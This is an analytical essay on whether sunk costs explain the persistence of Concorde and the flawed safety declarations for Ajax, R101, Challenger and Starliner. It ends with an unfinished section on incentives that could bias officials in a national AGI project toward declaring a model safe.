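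The British Cabinet approved Concorde anyway. Sir Peter Baldwin, then in the Cabinet secretariat, recalled that Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, settled the matter by saying he would not let de Gaulle do it alone. The French would have struggled to build it alone because, according to John McEnery, a later Concorde official, they had no engine that could power it.

Sunk costs cannot explain the decision to start Concorde, because there were hardly any at that point. Later decisions are harder to interpret because ministers had expected the project to lose money from the start, so they learned little from the news that it would. Commercial failure alone did not show them that the project had failed on their own terms, but losses many times larger than they had accepted should have.

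The treaty, signed on 29 November 1962, has seven short articles. It divides the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally between the two countries, but it sets no limit on cost and gives neither side a way to withdraw. Its scope grew during drafting. The July draft covered only feasibility studies, for which the Treasury would allow £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and by the end of the month it also covered producing one.

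Several of Owen's witnesses said the agreement lacked a break clause deliberately, but they gave different reasons. Christopher Benjamin, a private secretary at the Ministry of Aviation, once asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had led most of the negotiations, why there was none. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could begin something so large with the French by assuming that they would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the purpose was to bind the French, who were thought likely to back out. Aubrey Jones, who had first suggested the partnership to a French minister in 1959, was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and hoped that it would find a joint project harder to cancel.

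### Two chances to leave in 1964

The first serious doubts came within two years. The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister* (1964), which an adviser wrote for Alec Douglas-Home that June, puts the cost at £275 million (misprinted in the transcript as "£275 Billion"). The adviser thought that "the rational course would probably be to drop the Concord", as the British then spelled it. By the end of the year, the two countries would together have spent no more than £30–50 million, and Britain could write off its half.

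The adviser treated past spending as a small loss that Britain could accept, which is the opposite of the sunk cost effect. He still advised against cancelling, because the French were determined to continue and the aircraft had become a symbol of modernisation in Britain. He suggested avoiding a full commitment and reviewing the project in the autumn. On 25 June the Cabinet agreed that withdrawal was not politically practicable for the time being.

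Labour won the election that October and within ten days said it wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently as part of a drive against "prestige projects". Its leading ministers meant to cancel the aircraft. None of them had chosen it, so under both the psychological and career explanations, they should have found it easy to stop.

In January 1965 the British government gave up its attempt to cancel Concorde. Roy Jenkins, the minister of aviation, told Parliament that the government still had doubts about the economics but would stand by its treaty obligations. He later said the government's law officers had warned that France could sue at the International Court in The Hague and would win, perhaps getting £200 million in damages. He also feared that opponents would bring up the £200 million in every later argument about public spending. This fear resembles the wish not to look wasteful, but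 it concerned a possible future loss rather than money already spent.

Jenkins's figure of £200 million may be unreliable, because it was well above what Britain then expected to pay to finish its half of the aircraft. He may have been remembering a later estimate, since he was speaking 34 years afterwards and the same figure appears in Cabinet minutes from January 1968, when he was Chancellor of the Exchequer. Denza, who had worked on the calculation, said only that the figure rose with the cost of the plane.

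Other reasons favoured a reprieve. The government was about to cancel three military aircraft, and *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) quotes Jenkins's warning to colleagues that the British Aircraft Corporation, which was building Concorde, could not survive the "dual blow" of losing both it and the TSR-2 bomber. Jenkins also thought Labour's clumsy announcement had made things worse. The French had their own worries, and he believed a confidential approach could have led to a quiet joint cancellation. Handel Davies, an official in close touch with his French counterparts, had no doubt that the French would have gone to court, though he could not speak for their ministers.

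### Why cancelling looked more expensive than continuing

Denza explained that a court would have made Britain compensate France for the losses caused by an unlawful withdrawal. In June 1966 the Attorney-General said Britain would probably have to pay France's extra cost of finishing the aircraft alone. This measure of damages largely removed Britain's incentive to withdraw.

Suppose each country still has to pay 100 to finish. If Britain leaves, France has to pay 200 but can claim the extra 100 from Britain. Britain therefore pays 100 whether it stays or leaves, but if it leaves it gets no aircraft and no share of the sales. If the estimate doubles, Britain's bill doubles either way. Under this treaty, a rising cost, which is normally the best reason to cancel a project, gave Britain no financial reason to leave unless France wanted to leave too.

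Britain could owe damages only if it withdrew from Concorde, so they were not a sunk cost. Like any cancellation penalty, they should be counted in the decision, multiplied by the probability that Britain would have to pay them.

In January 1968, the British Cabinet weighed the savings from cancelling Concorde against the costs. According to its minutes, cancelling would save around £200 million, but the government would owe British firms about £50 million in charges and might have to pay up to £200 million in damages. The Attorney-General advised that Britain could probably withdraw without paying damages if it waited until 1969 and the aircraft had by then proved unsaleable.

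| Choice in January 1968 | Approximate cost to Britain |
| --- | --- |
| Withdraw now | Up to £200 million in damages + £50 million in charges = £250 million |
| Finish the project | £200 million |
| Continue until mid-1969, then withdraw lawfully | £100 million in spending + £50 million in charges = £150 million |

Waiting was reasonable on these figures, but the first row assumes that France would sue and win everything. If the chance of that was below 75%, withdrawing at once would have been cheaper than finishing, since 50 + 0.75 × 200 = 200. Ministers had good advice about who would win a case, but they were guessing about whether France would bring one. Sir Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, had asked in July 1967 whether it really would, and suspected that the French would be glad to be rid of the aircraft.

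The British government was relying on cost estimates that had always been too low. In 1966 Trend reported that Britain had spent £40 million and needed another £145 million to certify the aircraft as airworthy. By the end of 1974 Britain had spent £436 million, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1975), and the aircraft was still not certified. Inflation accounts for part of the difference, but even allowing for it, paying £200 million in damages might have cost Britain less than continuing, if a court had fixed the sum in the 1960s.

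Better forecasts were possible. In 1967 Peter Champion, who worked on Concorde at the British Aircraft Corporation, used the history of other aircraft to predict its weight, cost and delays. He underestimated the weight and the delays, but he said that his cost figures were much closer than any others he knew of. Colleagues called his paper dangerous nonsense, and the managing director told him to tear it up, though the director later changed his mind. This is Champion's own account, and he may have told it in his own favour, but it suggests that people could keep unwelcome estimates of future costs from ministers.

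Britain's plan to leave in 1969 depended on France accepting a test of commercial success. According to The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*, Benn, then minister of technology, championed the aircraft in public while privately seeking a deal that would let Britain withdraw if development costs passed £600 million. In 1968 he and the French transport minister exchanged letters on the aircraft's commercial prospects. Sakade, in *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, reports that by the end of 1969 the two governments disagreed about what the letters meant. Britain believed that an uneconomic project should end, while France wanted to proceed regardless of the forecasts.

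### Another chance in 1970

Edward Heath's Conservatives took office in June 1970, promising to stop supporting failing industries. Kelsey found that officials at the Ministry of Technology told their new minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was "not an economic project" and that cancelling it would save about £150 million. Officials responsible for the airlines wanted their minister to argue for cancellation. Foreign Office officials now thought that leaving the project would do little harm to Britain's negotiations to join the European Economic Community.

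Little of this reached the Cabinet. Rippon told his colleagues that it was too early to judge and that Britain needed to keep the French friendly, while the minister for the airlines entirely avoided the question of cancellation. Rippon had been a junior aviation minister when the project began, so he fits Staw's theory better than most of the people involved. But he may equally have believed in the aircraft all along, which would look the same in the records as self-justification.

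The Attorney-General put the possible damages at between £40 million and £230 million, so they could have been much less or much more than the saving from cancelling. In September Trend applied the forward-looking rule, telling ministers that further spending would make a loss even if they wrote off everything already spent and made the most favourable assumptions. Heath postponed the decision until flight tests due in March 1971, then postponed it again that month.

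Waiting for the tests was now harder to defend than in 1968, because officials had warned that it would effectively commit Britain for good. Meanwhile, the government turned down the BAC 3-11, a large subsonic airliner that many officials thought a better investment, partly because it could not afford both. In November 1971 Lord Rothschild, who ran Heath's policy unit, called Concorde "a commercial disaster" that should never have been started, but advised continuing for political reasons. By then Heath had rescued Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, and the negotiations with Europe were under way.

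### The 1974 review

By early 1974 British and French officials agreed that the market for Concorde had virtually disappeared. Ken Binning, who ran the project in Whitehall, recalled that Heath's ministers had decided to cancel it if the French would agree. Then Labour returned to power, and Benn, now industry secretary, published the government's figures. Before that, a parliamentary committee's report on the project had replaced some of the figures with asterisks, as Benn complained in debate (Hansard, 1974).

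On these figures, stopping would cost Britain £80 million over four years in contract and redundancy payments. Finishing 16 aircraft would cost £205 million if all but two sold, and £245 million if none sold beyond the nine that the two national airlines had agreed to take. Finishing was therefore £125–165 million more expensive, before counting compensation to France, which Binning said officials still thought Britain would probably have to pay if it stopped. The Attorney-General's 1970 range for that compensation ran from well below £125 million to well above £165 million, so either choice could have turned out cheaper.

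In July Harold Wilson, the prime minister, and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the new French president, agreed in about 15 minutes to finish the 16 aircraft and commit to nothing further. Binning remembered that they spoke of honour. Officials in the mid-1960s had assumed a production run of 150 aircraft. The manufacturers had wanted an improved version and many more than 16 aircraft, which would have cost Britain up to £515 million over the same four years.

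Kelsey therefore calls this a masked cancellation. The outcome partly supports the view that states do stop such projects, and it roughly matches what the principal-agent model predicts when outsiders can finally see the figures. But officials had recommended almost the same cut in December 1973, before Benn published anything, so publication may have made little difference.

### Jobs, France, prestige and the fear of admitting error

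Concorde supported up to 21,000 British jobs in 1974, including 9,000 in Bristol, where Benn had his parliamentary seat. Brian Trubshaw, the chief British test pilot, remembered a mass meeting at which somebody passed Benn a note saying that his job depended on the workers. If all 21,000 jobs would otherwise have been lost, the extra cost of finishing the aircraft was £6,000 to £8,000 per job, spread over four years. But officials had pointed out in 1970 that other employers quickly hired skilled workers after the TSR-2 project ended, so finishing Concorde probably saved far fewer jobs.

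The approaching 1970 election also discouraged cancellation. Barbara Castle, a Labour minister, wrote in her diary before the election that most of the Cabinet thought they could not cancel Concorde before the vote but wanted to do so immediately afterwards. Her diary supports the view that ministers continued the project to protect their careers, since they had not convinced themselves that the aircraft was worthwhile. Labour lost the election, so they never carried out the plan.

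Concern about relations with France discouraged Britain from cancelling Concorde but did not rule it out. Wilson's government left another joint project, the Airbus airliner, in 1969, and according to *Perfidious Albion?* this soured relations between the two countries. Kelsey adds that ministers worried that leaving both projects at once would cast doubt on their commitment to European cooperation. Having offended the French over Airbus, they had more reason to keep Concorde.

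The French government had its own reasons to continue. Sakade describes the aircraft as a symbol of national prestige and a source of employment in France, and Henri Perrier, who worked on the French flight tests, said that over 90% of the public opposed cancelling it in 1974. Even the Communist Party supported the project, because the Soviet Union was building a similar aircraft. Most of what Owen's witnesses said about French ministers' private doubts came from the British side, which had an interest in believing that the French also wanted to withdraw.

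If both governments wanted to leave the project in the 1960s, the treaty discouraged them from saying so, because whichever asked first would take the blame and perhaps the legal bill. This does not explain France's position by 1974, when it was proposing to build three more aircraft.

In Britain, prestige was the deciding factor in 1962 and was still influential 12 years later, when Benn told the Cabinet that nothing else Britain made was so far ahead of its rivals. By then Congress had ended the American supersonic airliner. This removed the competitor that British ministers had been racing, but it also made supersonic airliners one of the few fields in which Britain led the United States. There is less evidence that ministers feared admitting error. Power changed hands in 1964, 1970 and 1974, and each new government could have cancelled Concorde and blamed its opponents, but each reconsidered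 the project and kept funding it.

### Henderson's estimate and later historians

In 1977 the economist David Henderson, who had worked at the Ministry of Aviation, published a cost-benefit analysis of Concorde and the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, a British nuclear power station design. By Kelsey's account, Henderson estimated that the two programmes together had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. He called them two of the three worst civil investment decisions in history. He blamed government engineers who dominated the advice ministers received, and a civil service culture that discouraged officials from challenging other departments or taking personal responsibility for their recommendations.

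Kelsey, working from archives that Henderson could not use, agrees that engineers had too much influence and that departments shared information poorly. But by 1970 officials were often sceptical, and it was often ministers who kept doubts from the Cabinet. Kelsey also rejects Henderson's claim that the government learned nothing, pointing out that it cut back both programmes in the 1970s and stopped trying to overtake the United States with such projects.

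Historians disagree about whether withdrawing from Concorde would have saved money. Johnman and Lynch, who studied 1961 to 1964, concluded that cancelling would have cost Britain more than continuing. Sakade, who studied the 1970s, concluded that continuing cost more than the penalty for withdrawing would have. The different periods explain part of the disagreement. The answer also depends on whether the comparison uses the forecasts ministers had or the actual costs. No court ever ruled on the damages, so the penalty can only be estimated.

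### How much was due to money already spent

A few remarks in the records do sound like sunk-cost reasoning. In 1964 the top official at the Ministry of Aviation told the Treasury that Concorde should have been stopped before so much money and industrial effort had gone into it. In 1966 Trend thought that Britain had reached "the point of no return", though it had spent only £40 million of an expected £185 million. The reasons he listed were legal, industrial, technological and diplomatic. In 1974 Benn told Parliament that the "half a generation of skill, effort and craftmanship" in the aircraft deserved respect. These remarks are scattered over ten years, and none accompanied a calculation that counted past spending as a reason to continue.

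Cabinet minutes are incomplete, however. Benjamin searched the files and found no explanation for the missing break clause, although several people remembered the omission as deliberate. Ministers may have been influenced by past spending without admitting it, since Treasury officials would have attacked the argument at once. The records therefore cannot rule out a sunk cost effect, but there is little evidence for one. The treaty, jobs, elections and diplomacy are enough to explain why Britain stayed in the project, so its government is a poor example of what biologists named the Concorde fallacy.

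Signing the treaty was a way to lock in commitment, and at least some of the people behind it intended that. It made later escalation more likely by attaching a large penalty to stopping, although signing was not itself escalation of commitment because there was no failing project in 1962. The nuclear executive who wanted steel and concrete in the ground before opponents could challenge a licence was counting on other people's reluctance to waste money. The treaty deterred even ministers without that reluctance from cancelling, because the penalty was a future cost that a careful minister had to consider.

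Such a commitment can be sensible, since neither country would want to pay for half an aircraft if the other could walk away at any time, but the treaty gave more protection than that required. In 1966 Trend concluded that future agreements should set a cost ceiling, so that the partners could reconsider if costs rose too far. In 1973 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the decision to commit to completion in a single stage, with no points at which Britain could withdraw. A ceiling of twice the original estimate would still have protected each country against a partner that simply changed its mind. It would also have let them reconsider by July 1967, when the estimate had passed three times the original.

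## Whether commitment has bent declarations that a technology is safe

British ministers kept paying for Concorde mostly for reasons other than what it had already cost. Officials who have to declare a technology safe face a different calculation, and writing it out shows where an earlier commitment could affect it. Let p be the probability that the system causes serious harm, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit of using it now instead of waiting. Using it now is worth B − pL on average, so an official should declare it safe only if

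p < B/L.

Past spending does not appear in this rule. If B is 40 and L is 100, for example, the official can accept a risk of up to 40%, though few real technologies would have such a high limit.

Suppose the official initially sees a 20% chance that the system is dangerous. A test then produces a warning that is five times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. The warning multiplies the odds of danger by five, from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 1.25. That is a probability of about 56%, so the official should withhold the declaration. The table shows two ways a committed official could reach the opposite decision.

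| Official | How much likelier the warning is if the system is dangerous | Probability of harm | Highest acceptable risk | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has no stake in the project | 5 times | 56% | 40% | Withhold |
| Plays down the warning | 2 times | 33% | 40% | Declare safe |
| Would personally lose 20 by refusing | 5 times | 56% | 60% | Declare safe |

The second official misjudges the evidence. The third judges it correctly but, as in the principal-agent model, has a private reason to approve, which raises the value of approving from 40 to 60.

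Small biases would not change this decision. For it to change, the second official has to treat the warning as less than about 2.7 times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe, and the third has to face a private loss of more than about 16. In Arkes and Blumer's radar-plane story, past spending raised estimates of success by only about seven points. If a safety assessor's estimate of danger fell by the same amount, from 56% to 49%, it would still be well over the limit, so a shift of that size matters only when the estimate is already close to the limit.

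A second, independent warning of the same strength would stop both biased officials. The one who plays down warnings would reach 50%, and the one with a private stake would reach 86%. This kind of bias therefore delays a refusal more than it prevents one, provided the next warning comes before the accident.

Officials can also change what "safe" means, or when the word applies. They might count damage that the designers never intended as normal wear, or declare a machine safe provided that its users follow a maintenance routine. This is often legitimate, since every machine has limits on its use. But it also lets officials keep calling a machine safe after any number of warnings, because they can turn each one into another exception.

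### Distorted beliefs

*Stuck in the Past* (Eyal Biyalogorsky, William Boulding and Richard Staelin, 2006) tested two explanations for why managers persist with new products that are failing. Managers might want to stand by a launch decision they made, or they might start out optimistic and then give too little weight to bad news. The experiments pointed mainly to the second explanation. People held on to their favourable first impression after the evidence had turned against it, even when they had not made the launch decision themselves.

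This resembles the second row of the table. It also fits the failure to reproduce Staw's result, because if a favourable first impression were enough to cause the bias, personal responsibility would not be the main cause. A new assessor who read the project's hopeful forecasts before the test results could then become biased without having invested anything.

But the finding doesn't show that past spending causes the distortion. People are often optimistic about a product before anyone has spent much on it, and that optimism may be why they spend the money. To blame sunk costs for an overconfident safety declaration, an investigator would need some evidence that the investment increased confidence. None of the cases below provides a clear measurement of that.

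### The Ajax armoured vehicle

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds in south Wales for the British Army. According to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, the contract is worth £5.522 billion for 589 vehicles. By December 2021 the Ministry of Defence had paid £3.167 billion and received 26 vehicles. The programme had also missed target dates of July 2020 and June 2021 for "initial operating capability", the point at which a first squadron is ready to deploy.

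By then the ministry had publicly acknowledged concerns about noise and vibration inside the vehicles. UK Defence Journal's *Not possible to determine when Ajax will enter service* reproduces a statement in which a defence minister promised not to declare the vehicle ready until there was a long-term solution. The lawyer Clive Sheldon reviewed the programme in 2023 and found "optimism bias", according to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*. Forces News reports that he also found people reluctant to raise problems and senior staff sometimes reluctant to listen. The minister who presented the review told Parliament that the project had "turned the corner".

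The Army signed off on Ajax's readiness on 15 September 2025, according to a Commons debate (Hansard, 2026). The final decision belonged to Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the day before announcing his decision, Pollard asked the official responsible for the programme, three of the Army's most senior generals and the national armaments director whether the vehicle was safe. Pollard (2025) told Parliament that the assurances came in writing. They described the vehicle as "demonstrably safe", according to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*. Pollard declared it ready on 5 November.

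On 22 November, eight days into an exercise on Salisbury Plain, about 30 soldiers reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury; later counts reached 35. Pollard suspended training with the vehicle that week. In January 2026 he withdrew the declaration, and the official responsible for the programme lost the job. A ministerial review had found that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level" (Markson, 2026, *‘Angry is an understatement’*).

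In April, Pollard (2026) told Parliament that the Army's investigators had measured Ajax's noise and vibration at levels below the legal limits and found no single cause for the symptoms. They blamed a combination of badly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts, cold, poor air inside the vehicle, and differences in training and experience. A panel of 51 outside experts agreed. According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026), the panel judged the vehicle safe "when operated and maintained within the correct parameters" and made 41 recommendations.

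Jonathan Simcock, an engineer who once ran the government's major-projects authority, then reviewed the events that led to the declaration. In a report published on 30 November 2026, he concluded that the vehicle's quality in November 2025 had been "well short" of what real operations require. Felstead quotes him as saying that design and building faults had made the vehicles unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. But Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026).

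The panel's judgment was conditional and Simcock described the vehicles that soldiers actually had, so the two do not contradict each other. A vehicle might have a 10% chance of causing harm when crews maintain it properly and an 80% chance when they do not. If crews manage proper maintenance only half of the time, the overall risk is 45%, which is above the 40% limit in the earlier example even though the risk with proper maintenance is well below it. People declaring a hard-to-maintain vehicle safe therefore need to know how often soldiers can meet the conditions in the field.

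#### What the money had to do with it

According to Fox and Lion, Simcock identified the causes as optimism bias, poor communication, and failures of listening and assurance. Felstead quotes Simcock attributing the failure to "cultural and systemic issues". Neither explanation includes money already spent. This omission is only weak evidence against a sunk cost effect, because Simcock's task was to examine the events before the declaration, and people rarely write in a safety assurance that a vehicle has cost too much to fail.

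The history of British armoured vehicles looks at first like better evidence for sunk costs. The National Audit Office's *The cost-effective delivery of an armoured vehicle capability* (2011) includes a table of what the Ministry of Defence had spent on several projects since 1998. The last row is the project that became Ajax.

| Project | Spent by 2011 | Forecast still to spend | Status in 2011 |
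| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance vehicle (TRACER) | £131 million | None | Cancelled in 2001 |
| Multi-role vehicle (MRAV) | £57 million | None | Cancelled in 2003 |
| Utility vehicle (FRES UV) | £133 million | None | Suspended in 2008 |
| Specialist vehicle (FRES SV, later Ajax) | £142 million | £7,586 million | Delayed |

The ministry stopped three projects after spending £321 million on them in total, but kept Ajax, on which it had spent ten times as much by the end of 2021. A government influenced by sunk costs would behave like this, but so would one that counts only what is left to pay. A third explanation is that the Army needed Ajax more because each abandoned project had left it with fewer alternatives. *The Ajax programme* (2022), also by the National Audit Office, notes that defence reviews in 2015 and 2021 gave the vehicle a larger role and made the Army more dependent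 on it. That dependence raises B, the benefit of having the vehicle now, which an official is entitled to count.

The cancelled projects may have weakened the ministry's judgment as well. *Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, attributes a loss of expertise in government and industry to more than 15 years of failing to follow through on armoured vehicles. A government that has run down its own expertise has to rely on what companies tell it. In that case officials would misread warnings because they lacked the knowledge to interpret them, whether or not they had a large investment to protect.

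Refusing the declaration in November 2025 would have meant missing another date, but it would not have cancelled Ajax or wasted the money. The ministry had projected more than 180 deployable vehicles by the end of 2025, after missing its targets in 2020 and 2021, so a deadline explains the timing better than the sum already spent. Pollard has since promised that evidence, not "artificial timelines", will determine further training. That suggests he thought the schedule had been part of the problem, though it does not prove that anyone signed an assurance to meet it.

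Poor reporting is the best-documented cause. A minister who puts the risk of harm at 20% and never receives the warning will keep that estimate and declare the system safe, and would be right to do so given that information. Pollard seems to have suspected that something was missing, since he asked for a last reassurance, but he asked people who were already responsible for the vehicle or had backed it.

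The evidence about who was in charge counts against self-justification. Simcock found many of the same shortcomings as Sheldon, although a completely new set of leaders had taken over in between. The new leaders had not chosen Ajax and could easily have blamed the people who had. Pollard withdrew his own declaration about 11 weeks after making it. Students in Staw's experiment stood by their choices after bad news, but Pollard could say that his advisers had misled him, which made the reversal much less embarrassing.

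The finding that nothing was knowingly concealed is evidence against the strongest version of the career view, in which officials understand the danger and hide it. Milder versions are still possible. Someone who expects bad news to be unwelcome may describe a fault as minor, and the next person in the chain may leave out minor faults. Lynch (2026), in *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*, reports that soldiers' complaints about the vehicle went unheard.

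On the day Simcock's report came out, the ministry added £2.2 billion to the programme, taking its cost above £8 billion. Pollard said the money was mainly for maintaining and operating the vehicles and that the ministry had always planned to spend it. Ben Obese-Jecty, an opposition defence spokesman, objected that the government's investment plan had not accounted for it. If Pollard is right, only the smaller part of the sum, for improvements such as an automatic track tensioner, is new money in response to failure, and the increase is less of an escalation of commitment than its timing suggests.

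### The airship R101

Britain declared a troubled airship, R101, fit for service in 1930. The government had begun a programme in 1924 to connect the empire by airship. The Air Ministry built R101, and a private company built a second ship, R100. Lord Thomson, the air minister who launched the programme, lost office later in 1924 but returned to the same post in 1929.

The airship R101 turned out too heavy to carry a useful load to India, so in the summer of 1930 its builders cut it in two and added a section with another gasbag. In July an inspector, Frederick McWade, had warned that the gasbags were rubbing against the frame and leaking. He would not recommend another permit to fly until this was fixed. McWade's superior consulted Reginald Colmore, the official in charge of airship development, who thought padding would solve the problem, and the warning went no higher.

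The lengthened ship made one test flight, on 1 October, in calm weather. An engine fault prevented the crew from testing the ship at full speed. The ministry issued the certificate of airworthiness although two professors it had engaged to check the design had not completed their report. R101 left for India on the evening of 4 October and crashed a few hours later in a storm near Beauvais in northern France. The crash and fire killed 48 of the 54 people on board, among them Thomson, Colmore and the ship's chief designer.

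Thomson wanted to fly to India and return in time for a conference of the empire's leaders in London. In July he insisted that his staff keep to the programme because "I have made my plans accordingly", though shortly before the flight he told them not to let his impatience influence them. The public inquiry under Sir John Simon concluded that R101 would not have set out that evening without "reasons of public policy".

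The minister, Colmore and the designer were all on the passenger list, so they probably believed the airship was safe. A man who privately thought it unsafe might let others fly in it to protect his career, but would hardly board it himself. Their error therefore fits distorted beliefs or plain optimism better than deliberate deception. People lower down may have known better and kept quiet. The novelist Nevil Shute, who had worked as an engineer on the rival R100, later argued that officials who depended on their salaries felt unable to afford opposing the flight, though his judgment of the men who built R101 was harsh.

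Thomson fits Staw's theory well because he had started the programme himself. But waiting a month to test the ship in rough weather would have wasted none of the money already spent, so sunk costs alone don't explain the departure on 4 October well. The conference explains it better. R100 had also flown to Canada and back that summer, which made further delay to the government's own ship more embarrassing. After the crash, the government ended the programme and sold R100 for scrap, although R100 had worked. If British officials had been reluctant to waste earlier spending, they overcame that reluctance quickly once the danger was obvious.

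### The space shuttle Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to postpone the next morning's launch and not to launch below 53°F. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged some of the rubber rings that sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. The worst damage had come on the coldest launch, at 53°F, and the forecast for the night was below freezing.

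NASA's booster managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's executives asked for a private discussion. One executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Thiokol then withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The evidence for the warning was stronger than it looked that night. Several of the flights with damaged seals had taken place in warm weather, so people who compared only those flights could reasonably doubt that cold was the cause. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, also included the flights without damage, and found seal damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

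Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) later estimated the risk from information available before the launch. They put the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F, so waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. The replacement orbiter, Endeavour, cost about $1.7 billion. On the value of the orbiter alone, ignoring the crew, launching that morning made sense only if a delay would have cost more than about $190 million (0.11 × $1.7 billion), and postponing a launch cost far less than that.

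This makes it hard to explain the decision by sunk costs. Nobody proposed abandoning the shuttle, and waiting for a warmer day would not have wasted what had already been spent on it. Past spending could have mattered more in 1985, when managers knew about the damaged seals and kept flying while engineers worked on a better joint. Grounding the fleet then would have idled a system that had taken billions of dollars to develop. It would also have disrupted future missions when NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, which was a reason to keep flying that did not depend on past spending.

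The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself under pressure from NASA, against its engineers' advice, to satisfy a major customer. This resembles the case of the official who would suffer personally for refusing. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers had repeatedly examined the damage, judged it acceptable and flown again. Each successful flight made a little more damage seem normal. By January 1986, they were following their own rules when they accepted a risk that the original design had not allowed at all. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and she rejected the view that managers had knowingly gambled with lives.

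Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, gave an example of how the meaning of "safe" had changed. On one flight, gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three, although the seals were not supposed to burn at all. Feynman compared this to claiming that a bridge has a safety factor of three because a crack goes only a third of the way through a beam.

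Vaughan's explanation does not depend on sunk costs, since engineers could come to accept a fault in the same way on a cheap machine that flew often. Her explanation is harder to separate from self-justification, because anyone who declared the seals unsafe in 1986 was also implying that earlier approvals had been mistaken. But some of the Thiokol engineers who argued against the launch had gone along with those approvals and still changed their minds when the forecast changed. The people who reversed the recommendation did so after an explicit request to think like managers, which is closer to the Commission's account.

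Vaughan and the Commission may each be right about a different part of what happened, because years of accepting damage had made the engineers' warning look weak before Thiokol's managers had to decide whether to defend it.

### The decision to bring Starliner back empty

In June 2024 NASA sent two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner. They expected to stay about eight days. During the approach, five of the spacecraft's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working, and helium leaked from the system that fed them. The crew docked safely after four of the thrusters recovered.

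NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and in orbit. Boeing said it was confident that Starliner could bring the crew home, but NASA's engineers could not predict well enough how the thrusters would behave on the way down. On 24 August, the agency announced that the capsule would return without the astronauts. It landed safely in New Mexico on 7 September. Wilmore and Williams came back in March 2025 on a Dragon spacecraft built by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

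The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, because a return with a 5% chance of disaster would still end safely 19 times out of 20.

Both NASA and Boeing were heavily committed to the programme. NASA had awarded Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion in 2014 and wanted a second American spacecraft so that it would not depend on SpaceX. Boeing had agreed to a fixed price and had recorded losses of about $1.6 billion. Boeing, which had the most to lose, argued for carrying the crew, while NASA, which had lost less, refused. One would expect this if investment affected people's judgment, but Boeing's future sales also depended on the result, and its engineers may simply have interpreted the tests differently.

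Having Dragon available made it easier for NASA to refuse to return the crew on Starliner, and for a good reason. In the rule, B is the benefit of using the system now compared with the alternative. Suppose losing the crew counts as 100. If Dragon can collect the astronauts a few months later, returning on Starliner might gain only 1, and NASA should refuse at any risk above 1%. If the only alternative is to leave them on the station while supplies run down, the gain might be 40, and a 5% risk would be acceptable. At that risk, unbiased managers would refuse in the first case and accept in the second, even though the spacecraft and its faulty thrusters are the same. Dragon also made refusing easier for officials personally, because they could announce a way home in the same press conference.

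But NASA also had Dragon in June, when it approved Starliner's launch with a crew. Thrusters had already failed on Starliner's earlier flights without a crew, and NASA could have waited while SpaceX carried its astronauts. In February 2026 NASA classified the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware, and said that advocacy for the programme had gone too far. NASA and Boeing had spent almost as much by June as they had by August, so past spending cannot explain why NASA's decision changed. By August thrusters had failed with two astronauts on board, which was much harder to play down than the failures on the earlier flights.

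## Whether a national AGI project would be biased toward calling its model safe

No national AGI project is known to exist, so predictions must rely on a loose analogy with projects like Concorde and Ajax. The analogy is loose because an AGI project could reuse most of what it buys, its model would lose value within months, and its worst failure could be far worse than a crash. The table shows whether the main features of such a project would make a safety declaration more or less likely under each of the three views.

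| Feature | Past investment biases judgment | Officials protect careers | Officials weigh only future costs and benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large training bill | Towards "safe" | Towards "safe", because a withheld model looks like waste | No effect |
| Reusable chips and staff | Less pressure | Less pressure, unless voters count the whole budget as lost | Cheaper to refuse |
| Public promises | Towards "safe" | Strongly towards "safe" | Little effect |
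| Ambiguous tests | Room for a hopeful reading | Cover for an approval they doubt | Towards more testing |
| Secrecy | Nobody to challenge the hopeful reading | Hides private doubts | No direct effect |
| Possible catastrophe | Towards caution, if they believe in the danger | Towards caution, up to what they could personally lose | Strongly towards caution |

On Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast, the project would take a few years at most, so the leaders who chose the technical approach would probably still be in charge when the model was judged. Concorde, by contrast, outlasted three changes of government. Keeping the same leaders could bias the judgement if leaders justify their own choices, but the closest repetitions of Staw's experiment give that idea little support. The organisational pressures that Ross and Staw described would also have less time to build up in a short project, because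 fewer suppliers and regions would come to depend on it.

### What a refusal would waste

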